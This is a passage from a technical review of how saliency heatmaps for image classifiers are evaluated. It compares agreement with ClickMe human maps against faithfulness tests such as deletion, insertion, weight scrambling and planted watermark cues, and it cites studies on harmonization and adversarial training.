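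If the network is nearly certain that the image is a husky, the right-hand side is almost exactly the gradient of the husky score. During training, the algorithm follows this gradient for 20 steps to produce artificial images, then adjusts the network to rate real images above them. This directly pushes the gradients to point towards plausible pictures. Moderate generative training may give the network more human-like features, or it may mainly make its gradients cleaner. The ClickMe score alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but the other five tests, which don't use heatmaps, make it less likely that only the gradients changed.

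### Do better models really look less human?

The decline in agreement could come from the networks themselves or from how gradient maps represent them. Several results suggest that the maps contribute to the decline.

The clearest example of a model's score depending on the heatmap method is in the appendix to the 2022 paper by Fel and colleagues. They also tried attention rollout on their vision transformer, which multiplies the attention weights of successive blocks to trace how information from each patch reaches the class token. These maps correlated with ClickMe at 0.393. The same transformer's gradient maps scored 28.7% of the ceiling, a raw correlation of about 0.19, while the top network, DenseNet121, scored 38% of the ceiling. If 0.393 is also a raw correlation, it is 60% of the ceiling, well above DenseNet121. If it has already been divided by the ceiling, the transformer roughly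 ties with DenseNet121. Either way, the transformer no longer looks much less human than DenseNet121 when attention rollout replaces its gradient maps.

Rollout maps are coarse and smooth, which may help them. But coarseness can't be the whole difference, because the trade-off remained after the gradient maps were shrunk by a factor of 16. For a 224-pixel image, this gives the 14 × 14 grid that a standard vision transformer uses.

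Gradients may also explain why adversarially trained networks do well. This training makes the class score less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, and a gradient map shows that sensitivity. Fel's thesis connects robustness with human-like explanations more generally, especially in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than their input does. A network may therefore rise in the ranking because its gradients are easier to read.

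Other evidence suggests that the networks themselves are responsible for the decline. The reveal experiment showed a similar decline without heatmaps. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* reports another in how well networks predict recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Researchers fit a linear model that predicts the neurons' responses from a network's internal activity, then test it on new recordings. The predictions improved as networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse as accuracy rose further. A second set of recordings showed the same reversal. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with above-human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses only as well as a small network from 2019.

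Christian and colleagues found a difference between architectures without using gradients. In their captioning models, convolutional image encoders agreed with people more than transformer encoders did, by 6 to 17 percentage points of the human ceiling. The choice of text decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement, compared with 9% for the image encoder. Architecture can therefore lower agreement even when the training is the same, and some of the decline in agreement may reflect the move to transformers more than the rise in accuracy.

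Shortcuts are a third explanation. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset but isn't part of the object, like the agency watermark on the husky photographs. ImageNet contains both label errors and shortcuts, and a network can gain accuracy by learning them. Fel and colleagues consider this explanation as likely as the idea that the networks have become better than people. The relabelled ImageNet used in 2025 no longer penalises a network for naming a second object in the picture, but it uses the same photographs, so shortcuts in the backgrounds remain.

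If shortcuts are the cause, the decline in agreement is real, since the networks do use different evidence from people. But the decline would reflect ImageNet as much as accurate networks in general. A direct test, which needs no heatmap, would hide the regions that players painted and check whether the most accurate networks still name the object more often than older ones do.

We think the most accurate ImageNet networks probably use images less like people do than some older networks, because the reveal experiment and the neural recordings both support this. We trust the size of the ClickMe decline much less, because it depends on a heatmap method that may describe older and more robust networks better.

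### Training an attention network on the maps

Researchers can train networks to resemble people if the networks don't do so on their own. Linsley and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced ClickMe. They added an attention module to six layers of a ResNet-50. The module multiplies each layer's activity by a mask that strengthens some signals and weakens others. One part weights each feature across the whole image, another weights each location, and the module learns how to combine the two.

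To compare the mask with a ClickMe map, the researchers reduced it to a single number per location, the overall strength of the mask across features. With $h^l$ for the ClickMe map shrunk to the size of layer $l$ and $a^l$ for the reduced mask, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{h^l}{\|h^l\|}-\frac{a^l}{\|a^l\|}\right\|$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The second penalises masks that differ from the human map. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in scale, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the maps. This distance is 0 for identical patterns and about 1.41 for maps with no overlap. The researchers tried several values of $\lambda$ and chose 6, which improved both classification and agreement with the human maps.

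The model versions below were trained from scratch on the part of ImageNet with ClickMe maps, which is why their error rates are so high. In the third column, 100% is the average agreement between two players.

| Network | Classification error | Agreement with ClickMe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68% | 43.61% |
| ResNet-50, activity trained on ClickMe | 61.32% | 31.18% |
| Attention network, no maps | 53.90% | 64.21% |
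| Attention network, bounding boxes | 58.14% | 76.42% |
| Attention network, ClickMe maps | 49.29% | 88.56% |

The bounding-box network was a control trained on rectangles drawn around each ClickMe map, which show roughly where the painted area is but not which parts of the object matter most. Rectangles produced half of the gain in agreement (12.2 of 24.4 points) but increased the classification error by 4.2 points, so a network's attention can become more human-like while its predictions get worse. The full maps reduced the error by 4.6 points.

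ClickMe maps improved classification less when there was more training data. When the researchers trained on all of ImageNet, with human maps for about 16% of the images, the error was 27.28% without maps, 27.24% with boxes and 26.17% with ClickMe maps. The detail in the ClickMe maps still lowered the error by about one percentage point.

The researchers trained the network on the same quantity they scored, the strength of the mask, which makes the rise from 64.21% to 88.56% less surprising. The test shows that the network learned to predict where players would paint on other photographs, but this is less certain because the training and test photographs may overlap.

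### Harmonization

Harmonization, which Fel and colleagues introduced with their ranking, trains a network's gradient map instead of a special attention module. It works with any network that has usable gradients. With $s$ for the gradient map and $h$ for the ClickMe map, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\,z(P_i(s))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+\big\|_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

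- **$P_i$** is level $i$ of a pyramid of increasingly coarse maps. The first level is the original map, and each later one is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before. A gradient map that is bright a few pixels from where a player painted scores badly at the first level but well at the coarser ones. This suits ClickMe's imprecise brush strokes.
- **$z$** standardises a map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without it, a network could change the loss just by making all its gradients larger or smaller.
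- **The plus sign** sets everything below a map's average to zero, so only the more important areas count.
- **$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$** is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much agreement matters beside it.
- **The last term** penalises large weights $\theta_j$, a standard way to limit overfitting.

Suppose the husky photograph has only four regions: snow, flank, ears and muzzle. Players give them importance 0, 0, 2 and 6, and the network's gradient map has 1, 1, 1 and 5. After standardising and removing negative values, the human map becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.63) and the gradient map becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.73), so the distance between them is 0.10. If the gradient map were instead highest on the snow (5, 1, 1, 1), the distance would be 2.38. The ears, whose human importance equals the average, add nothing to either distance.

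The researchers harmonized four networks: VGG16, ResNet-50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer. They trained each one on all of ImageNet's training images and left out the first term for images without ClickMe maps. The transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Accuracy improved by similar amounts for VGG16 and ResNet-50 but hardly at all for EfficientNetB0.

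The new training schedule could have caused some of the accuracy gains. The researchers checked this by training VGG16 and ResNet-50 on the same schedule without the ClickMe term, and both models matched but did not exceed their published accuracy. They don't report the same check for the transformer, so it is less certain that its 4% gain came from the ClickMe term.

The harmonized transformer must have learned something about where the important parts are in each photograph, because simply marking the centre can't explain its new agreement score of 72.6%. The average ClickMe map scored lower than DenseNet121's 38%, so a network that had learned only this average would also fall well short of the transformer's score.

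### Fine-tuning a transformer on human attention

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tunes only the attention weights of a trained vision transformer, about a third of its parameters. The human target is SALICON's task-free viewing data, not ClickMe. The loss gives equal weight to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human map and the transformer's attention rollout map, and to a penalty on any change to the final class token, which is the input to the unchanged classifier.

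The study's control was a second transformer trained the same way, but on human maps that belonged to other pictures. Training on the correct maps gave higher agreement than this control or the original network on all five metrics. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary ImageNet images, on distorted ones and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. For ordinary ImageNet, the data were 222 times as likely if the two networks were equally accurate as if they were not.

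The model kept its accuracy, but the loss was designed to ensure this, since the predictions barely change if the final class token barely changes. The rollout map moved closer to human attention while the output stayed nearly the same, so at least some of the change in the map apparently had little to do with what the network predicts. This makes the new heatmaps harder to interpret.

The study argues that training changed more than the maps' surface appearance, because the network also acquired human biases that weren't specified in the loss. The table gives the difference in attention density between two kinds of object, so a positive number means a preference for the first kind.

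| Preference | People | Original network | Trained on other pictures' maps | Trained on the right maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living over non-living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small over large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |

The study's main argument is that the preference for large objects reversed, which would be hard to explain if the network were merely copying where people look. We disagree, because attention density is an average over the map, so mixing some of the human map into the original shifts the density in proportion. A blend containing 19% of the human map would bring the preference for large objects to zero, and any more would reverse it. The biases are properties of the maps that the network learned to imitate, so they aren't independent evidence. Mismatched maps also produced about half of the change for living things and 40% of the change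 for small objects.

The procedure failed on a ResNet-50, lowering the Pearson correlation between its Grad-CAM heatmaps and the human maps from 0.39 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Harmonization improved both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so the failure more likely comes from this procedure, which retrained only the last block of the network and used a different loss weight, than from the architecture. The study itself suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this kind of training because their attention weights are separate from the rest of the network.

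### What the score shows after training

Once a network has trained on human maps, a high score on new photographs shows that the training worked and generalises. The score is no longer evidence that learning to recognise objects leads a network to human strategies, because the researchers supplied those strategies. Ranking a harmonized transformer against ordinary networks as if the test were the same for all of them would also be unfair.

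Evidence that the training didn't target is more informative. This table collects what the studies offer.

| Evidence | What is new compared with training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention network on COCO photographs | A different set of images | Overlap with object outlines rose from 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Attention network's smoothed gradients | A different heatmap | More focus on faces, tyres and headlights, judged by eye |
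| Harmonized networks on Clicktionary | Maps from a game with human partners | Better agreement than ordinary networks of similar accuracy |
| Harmonized transformer's attention rollout | A different heatmap | No improvement (0.393 before, 0.38 after) |
| Harmonized transformer in the reveal experiment | Predictions instead of heatmaps | Closer to the human curve |
| Harmonized networks under adversarial attack | Predictions instead of heatmaps | More human-like sensitivity |
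| Harmonized networks and monkey neurons | Brain recordings | Better predictions of the neurons |

Testing on new images and new human maps rules out memorisation, but the network may still have learned only to produce human-looking heatmaps. That learning can be specific to one kind of map. Harmonization greatly changed the transformer's gradient map but barely changed its rollout map. Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonization changes how the transformer combines information for its decisions, but not how it allocates attention. That is plausible, but a simpler reading is that training improves the kind of map it targets.

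The reveal experiment is the best answer to this worry, because a network can't improve its classification of partly hidden pictures just by producing a nicer heatmap. The experiment isn't completely independent of the training target, since it reveals regions that people marked, and the harmonized transformer had learned to be sensitive to such regions. The adversarial and neural results are further from that target, and *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* cites both as reasons to think that harmonization changes how networks process images.

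Thomas Serre, whose group created ClickMe, is an author of all four studies in this section that use it. Results from another group would be more informative than another score from his. Results from a harmonized network trained with each photograph paired with another photograph's ClickMe map, the control used in the 2026 fine-tuning study, would also be more informative. If that network also moved towards the human curve in the reveal experiment, the improvement would come from the extra training term in general rather than from what people marked in each picture.

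## Testing whether the heatmap reflects the model

A ClickMe score can't show whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. To test that, a researcher has to change the image, the model's weights or the training data and see what happens.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and records how quickly the network loses confidence.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.
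2. Replace the top 1% with a fill colour such as grey, run the network again and record the probability of the explained class.
3. Repeat with the next 1% until the whole picture is grey.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

If the network relied on the highlighted pixels, the probability should collapse early, so a small area is good. Insertion starts from the grey picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. It resembles the reveal experiment on people and networks, except that a heatmap sets the order.

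Suppose the husky photograph has four equal regions: face, body, left snow and right snow. One heatmap ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse. The table gives the probability of "husky" as regions are deleted.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.225 |
| Snow first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.675 |

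With straight lines between the points, the area for the face-first heatmap is $0.25\times(0.45+0.30+0.10+0.05+0) = 0.225$, a much better score. Its insertion score, calculated the same way from the other row, is 0.675. Removing the snow and then the body produces the same pictures as adding the face and then the body, in the opposite order. So with the same fill colour, a heatmap's insertion score always equals the deletion score of the reversed heatmap.

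Deletion and insertion can legitimately disagree. If the network can recognise the husky from either its face or its body, the face alone gives a high insertion score, but deleting the face barely lowers the probability.

### The trouble with removed pixels

As in the reveal experiment, a network may lose confidence just because a picture full of grey holes is unfamiliar. Nielsen and colleagues object to both tests for this reason. They add that retraining the network on damaged pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the test then evaluates a different network.

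The fill can also have a meaning. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) points out that black pixels in a picture of a matchstick mean darkness. In the husky photograph, black patches would change the snow drastically but barely change the dog's dark nose, so a heatmap that marks the snow could get a better deletion score than it deserves.

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) tested eight heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet validation images. They also used ROAD, a version of deletion that fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours. The table shows four of the methods, with a second entry for SmoothGrad after blurring. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. RISE covers the image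 with random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's confidence.

| Heatmap | Deletion, grey fill (low is good) | ROAD (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.447 | 0.387 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.565 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.642 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.616 |

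Integrated Gradients came first of the eight on deletion with grey fill and next to last on ROAD. By our calculation, the rankings from deletion and insertion correlate at −0.62, while those from ROAD and insertion correlate at 0.90. (The paper's text describes gradient methods as doing well on ROAD, but its own figures show the opposite.)

The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad mark scattered pixels. Replacing scattered pixels with grey disrupts a network badly, but ROAD can reconstruct them from neighbouring pixels. Grey fill therefore favours scattered heatmaps, while ROAD favours compact ones. Blurring SmoothGrad's heatmaps added no information about the network, yet it cut their ROAD score from 0.447 to 0.185.

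Switching between simple fills matters less. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* uses black and reports the same trends with blur, noise and other fills. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that deletion scores with grey and with random noise correlated at 0.965. We would report deletion scores for both a simple fill and ROAD, and trust a difference between two heatmap methods only if it appears in both.

The tests are more reliable when the heatmaps have similar shapes. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 pictures of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. The broader Grad-CAM maps were more faithful to the model, scoring better on both deletion (0.081 against 0.110) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774).

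Nielsen and colleagues propose a test that repeatedly adds a small multiple of the heatmap to the image, rather than removing parts of the image, and records how far the network's accuracy falls. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best, as expected, because a small change to an image affects the score most when it follows the gradient. Grad-CAM came last for all three networks, but they computed it at the first convolutional layer, where it works poorly.

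### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing each new heatmap with the original.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. These heatmaps look sharp and sensible because they trace the outlines in the photograph, much as an edge detector does without any training.

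The test result can depend on the similarity metric. After scrambling, the absolute values of Integrated Gradients kept much of their order and the outline of a bird remained visible, but the rank correlation of the signed values dropped to zero almost immediately. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps produced after scrambling stayed about as close to their originals as the Guided Backpropagation maps did. This is consistent with SSIM's tendency to give high scores to maps that share a dark background, which is a reason not to use SSIM alone here.

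Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation changed too, but it still highlighted plausible parts of the object, even though the network had learned no general relationship between objects and labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the task can distort the comparison, because two very different networks may rightly produce similar heatmaps if a picture contains only one thing worth highlighting. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Failing the original test is therefore a warning sign that a method ignores the network, but not quite proof.

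Passing the test proves even less. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease, found that scrambling the model's last stage and classifier made its Grad-CAM maps almost uniform. This shows that the maps depend on the learned weights, but random noise computed from the weights would also change completely. The test can rule out a heatmap method, but it can't show that the highlighted regions are the right ones.

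Scoring the scrambled network's heatmaps against the human maps from ClickMe gives another baseline, which includes whatever the architecture and the heatmap method contribute by themselves. If the trained network scores only slightly higher, its agreement with the human maps has little to do with what it learned.

### Planting a cue

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that real photographs have no correct heatmap to compare with, and deletion and scrambling don't supply one. A researcher can get around this by adding a cue to the training images, such as a watermark on most of the dog photos, and confirming that the network relies on it. A faithful heatmap must then highlight the cue, even if people consider other parts of the image more important. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses the same idea with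 backdoor triggers, which are small patterns that make a network give a chosen answer.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran an unusually careful version of this test with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three training sets, one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The table shows each network's AUC, the probability that it gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat.

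| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% / 20% | Tested with 50% / 50% | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network in the top row relied on the watermark, since its AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. The network in the middle row did equally well on all three test sets. A good heatmap method should distinguish between the two networks.

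The researchers tested five heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP. For each test photograph, with and without the watermark, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's training set explained at most 3%. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

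Some of this importance may be justified. The watermark slightly disturbed the network that had never seen one, and the network in the middle row may have used the watermark's area to infer what lay underneath. But these explanations don't apply to the network that relied on the watermark. For that network, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat", yet the heatmap gave the area only about average importance on clean photographs.

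Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or plain gradients, and their result may not extend to those methods. Several of the methods they did test multiply gradients by pixel values, which favours bright areas. In a related experiment, the watermark received much less importance when bright areas had low numerical values.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a smaller demonstration that does include Grad-CAM. It trains a network to rely on a marker in one corner and checks whether the heatmap's highest point falls there.

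| Test images | Grad-CAM | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 100% | 96% |
| Without the marker | 92% | 56% |

Neither method often peaked in that corner for a network that had never trained on the marker, so both distinguished the two networks, unlike the methods in the watermark study. The textbook treats Grad-CAM's 92% as a strength, since the network still relies on that corner when it is empty. We agree that this helps find a shortcut, but a person looking at one clean photograph would see a bright patch over an empty corner and might dismiss it as an error.

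*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied the share of training images that contained the cue, a watermark on photographs of horses and zebras. When 25% of the images had a watermark, the watermarked area had an average importance rank of about 2.3, but the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At higher shares, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the change in accuracy grew to 50%. The heatmaps can therefore reveal a shortcut before it affects accuracy much, but their ranking is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

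Planted cues are usually simpler than what networks learn from ordinary photographs, so a heatmap method that correctly highlights a corner marker may still fail with a husky's fur. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) provides more natural image sets, selected to contain class-specific biases, along with heatmaps and human descriptions of what the heatmaps highlight.

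### Human attention as a heatmap

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu et al., 2023) applies the deletion and insertion tests to human attention maps as if they were heatmaps. If networks and people use the same regions, these maps should score well.

The classification experiment used 144 ImageNet photographs from 18 categories and two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception, which classified 91% and 89% of them correctly. The human maps came from eye tracking in two tasks. In one, people named the object aloud as quickly as they could. In the other, they saw the label and typed an explanation of why it fitted, as if writing for a young child.

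The researchers ran a deletion test, which replaced 1% of the picture with random colours at each of 100 steps, and an insertion test, which added 1% of the picture to a black image at each step. They scored the change in the network's output, so a larger area under the curve means greater faithfulness in both tests. The human maps from the naming and explanation tasks were less faithful than the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps. The paper shows this in graphs without printing the values. Maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task, and they also matched the networks' heatmaps better.

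Liu and colleagues conclude that people and classifiers use different features. They suggest that people who only name an object look at just enough to recognise it, whereas people who explain a label look at everything relevant, which is closer to what a network uses. ClickMe players also worked from a label, so their maps may be closer to the explanation task, but the participants in this study did not paint maps.

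For object detection, the researchers used driving scenes and two networks, Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, which locate and name vehicles and people. An eye tracker recorded people's gaze as they searched for vehicles in two sets of 160 images, with 49 people viewing one set and 27 the other. The human maps were more faithful than the networks' own heatmaps in most insertion tests and in deletion for Yolo-v5s, but not in deletion for Faster R-CNN. The researchers distrust that result because Faster R-CNN's heatmaps break up into small fragments.

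They infer that people and detectors use similar features, but that existing heatmap methods fail to capture what detectors use. This is plausible because a detector has to locate each vehicle, which is hard to do from background such as the sky, whereas a classifier can use any part of the picture that predicts the label.

The researchers also used eight trainable settings to make the heatmaps resemble human attention. This made classifiers' heatmaps less faithful, but for detectors it mostly improved both faithfulness and agreement with human attention. The table shows where the improvement came from. Higher is better in every column.

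| Detector and adjustments | Correlation with human maps | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s, none | 0.355 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| Yolo-v5s, smoothing only | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| Yolo-v5s, all | 0.691 | 0.566 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN, none | 0.535 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN, smoothing only | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Faster R-CNN, all | 0.720 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

Smoothing alone produced more than 90% of each gain for Yolo-v5s. For Faster R-CNN, the other adjustments raised agreement from 0.640 to 0.720 without making the heatmaps noticeably more faithful. The human maps are also smooth, which may explain part of their advantage over the detectors' fragmented heatmaps. Blurring both kinds of map equally before testing faithfulness would show how much of the advantage comes from smoothness.

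Liu and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps with higher human agreement were more faithful across driving scenes. When they measured faithfulness by insertion, the correlation was 0.18 for Yolo-v5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. When they used deletion, both correlations were slightly negative and not significant. Human agreement accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in faithfulness, even on the task where people and networks seem most alike.

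### Networks with more sensible-looking heatmaps

Adversarially trained networks rank high on ClickMe, and their gradient maps look cleaner to people. Nourelahi and colleagues applied nine heatmap methods to 12 ImageNet networks to test whether these heatmaps are also better explanations. The adversarially trained networks' heatmaps located the labelled object significantly better with gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with Grad-CAM or with methods that alter the image.

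In the faithfulness tests, adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and worse on insertion, whatever the heatmap method, probably because they were less confident. The ordinary ResNet-50 assigned its predictions an average probability of 0.89, and the adversarially trained version 0.56. A curve that starts lower encloses a smaller area even if the heatmap is no better, and a smaller area counts as better on deletion but worse on insertion. Across networks, average confidence correlated with the deletion score at 0.88, so raw deletion and insertion scores shouldn't be used to compare models. Dividing each curve by the probability for the intact image would remove part of the problem.

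Nielsen and colleagues trained one network on noisy images and used a Bayesian design for another. They too found no consistent gain in faithfulness across heatmap methods, although on their own test the Bayesian network did better with plain gradients.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels but made them change more between similar images for which the network gave nearly the same output. Adding a blur inside the network reduced this instability, and 65 participants rated the resulting heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy. The researchers report that the blur did not reduce faithfulness on ROAD. However, on a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% for the ordinary network to 66.6% for the adversarially trained one with the blur, so the more trusted heatmaps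 came from a much less accurate classifier.

On this evidence, adversarial training makes gradient maps more plausible, but nobody has shown that it makes them more faithful. A planted cue would be a fairer test than deletion because its target doesn't change with the network's confidence.

### Combining the two results

In the table below, human agreement is high if the heatmap scores clearly better than the centre baseline. Faithfulness is high if the heatmap passes three tests. On deletion and insertion, it must score better than a random order and at least as well as the ClickMe map. It must also change when the model's weights change, and highlight a planted cue in a network of the same design.

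| Human agreement | Faithfulness | Likely situation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network relies on much the same regions as people marked | Test it on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints |
| High | Low | The heatmap looks right but misdescribes the network | Don't present it as an explanation; try another layer or method and repeat the faithfulness tests |
| Low | High | The network relies on something that people didn't mark | Hide that region in many photographs; if it is a shortcut, correct the training data |
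| Low | Low | The heatmap says little about the network | Check the explained class, the signs and the alignment of the maps, then change the method before judging the network |

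## What agreement with people can and cannot stand for

It is tempting to conclude that a heatmap is correct because it matches a ClickMe map. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People marked region R, the husky's face, as useful for recognising the husky.
2. The heatmap also marks R.
3. So the heatmap correctly shows what the network used.

People's opinion of region R is evidence that the network used R only if the network relies on the same regions as people do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* identifies this as the assumption behind scoring heatmaps against human annotations, and calls it erroneous because classifiers often exploit shortcuts.

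Adding the premise makes the argument valid but not very useful. Someone who already knows that the network relies on the face doesn't need a heatmap, and people usually consult an explanation because they don't know what the network relies on.

If most networks rely on the object, a heatmap that marks the husky's face is probably right about what the network used. But for the same reason, so is a heatmap from a program that ignores the network and puts a bright patch on every face.

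### The watermark case

Suppose a researcher has ten husky classifiers. Eight rely on the dog's face and two on a photo agency's watermark. Heatmap method A always highlights whatever the classifier relied on, while method B always highlights the face. Suppose also that a heatmap on the face scores 0.50 against the ClickMe maps and one on the watermark scores 0.

| Method | Score on the eight face networks | Score on the two watermark networks | Average score | Networks explained correctly |
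|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 |

A researcher who chooses by average score will choose B, even though B's whole advantage comes from the two networks it gets wrong. A would have to score 0.625 on the other eight to match B's average. If the researcher then used B to check an eleventh network for shortcuts, B would highlight the face regardless of what that network relied on.

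*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) predicts how a metric that rewards plausible heatmaps will score each combination of model and heatmap.

| What the model relies on | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| What people would expect | High | Low |
| Something else | Low | Uncertain |

Method B's heatmaps of the watermark networks belong in the "uncertain" cell, and they score high. The "low" in the top row seems too definite. Wang and Wang themselves point out that an edge detector, which ignores the model, can do well in the pointing game.

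Wang and Wang also built a model whose correct explanation is known. It recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products, so each product is exactly what that pixel contributed. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel for every digit, so that this pixel always contributed most. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing-game score of the exact explanation fell from 100% to 0%.

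The corner pixel raises the scores of all ten digits equally and never affects which digit the model chooses, so a critic could reasonably say that a heatmap highlighting that pixel deserves a low score. This objection doesn't apply to the watermark, because erasing it changes the prediction.

Wang and Wang's other example uses an untrained VGG16, which classified only 0.10% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. After they altered the images in ways that people can't see, the same network classified 99.96% of them correctly. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps looked much less sensible than those of a trained network. That may be appropriate, since the two networks classify images in very different ways, but a plausibility metric would give Grad-CAM a lower score for these heatmaps.

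Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch with human expectations should count against the model, not the explanation. This is safe only once the heatmap has passed separate tests of faithfulness. Otherwise, as Müller, Thoß and colleagues explain in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, low similarity has three possible causes: the network may use unsuitable regions, the heatmap may misrepresent the network, or people may be mistaken about which regions matter.

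### What the human map leaves out

People mark the parts of an image they believe are useful, which may not be the parts that caused them to recognise the object. A ClickMe player has usually recognised the object before painting anything, so the painting is a later judgement about what helped.

Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues divided pictures of complex scenes into 50 segments and asked people to rank the segments by relevance. People ranked the main object's segments first and neglected its surroundings. A new group then saw the segments one at a time and had to work out the category. They needed fewer segments when a heatmap method had chosen the order than when people had. Neglecting the surroundings is probably less of a problem for most ClickMe images, because surroundings matter less in a close-up of, for example, a dog.

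Both maps also record only location. A person could recognize a husky by the shape of its ears while the network uses the texture of the fur on them, and the two maps could still match perfectly.

What people mark also depends on their expertise. A breeder might mark details that separate huskies from similar breeds, while a casual player marks the face. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* acknowledges that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert, although it didn't test this.

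The paper does include a task in which novices had little idea what to look for. They had to learn how a network distinguished leaves from two plant families. The leaves have similar outlines, so the useful clues were in details such as the veins and edges. The novices could hardly have painted a good importance map beforehand. Agreement with human maps is therefore least informative when people have the most to learn from an explanation, unless experts supply the maps.

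### One human map, several questions

Even an expert's map applies only to the question the expert was asked. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* classifies the questions a heatmap can be used to answer by whether they concern one answer alone or compare it with an alternative, and by whether they concern a specific class or a broader group.

| | Specific class | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| One answer alone | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
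| Compared with an alternative | Why a husky and not a malamute? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

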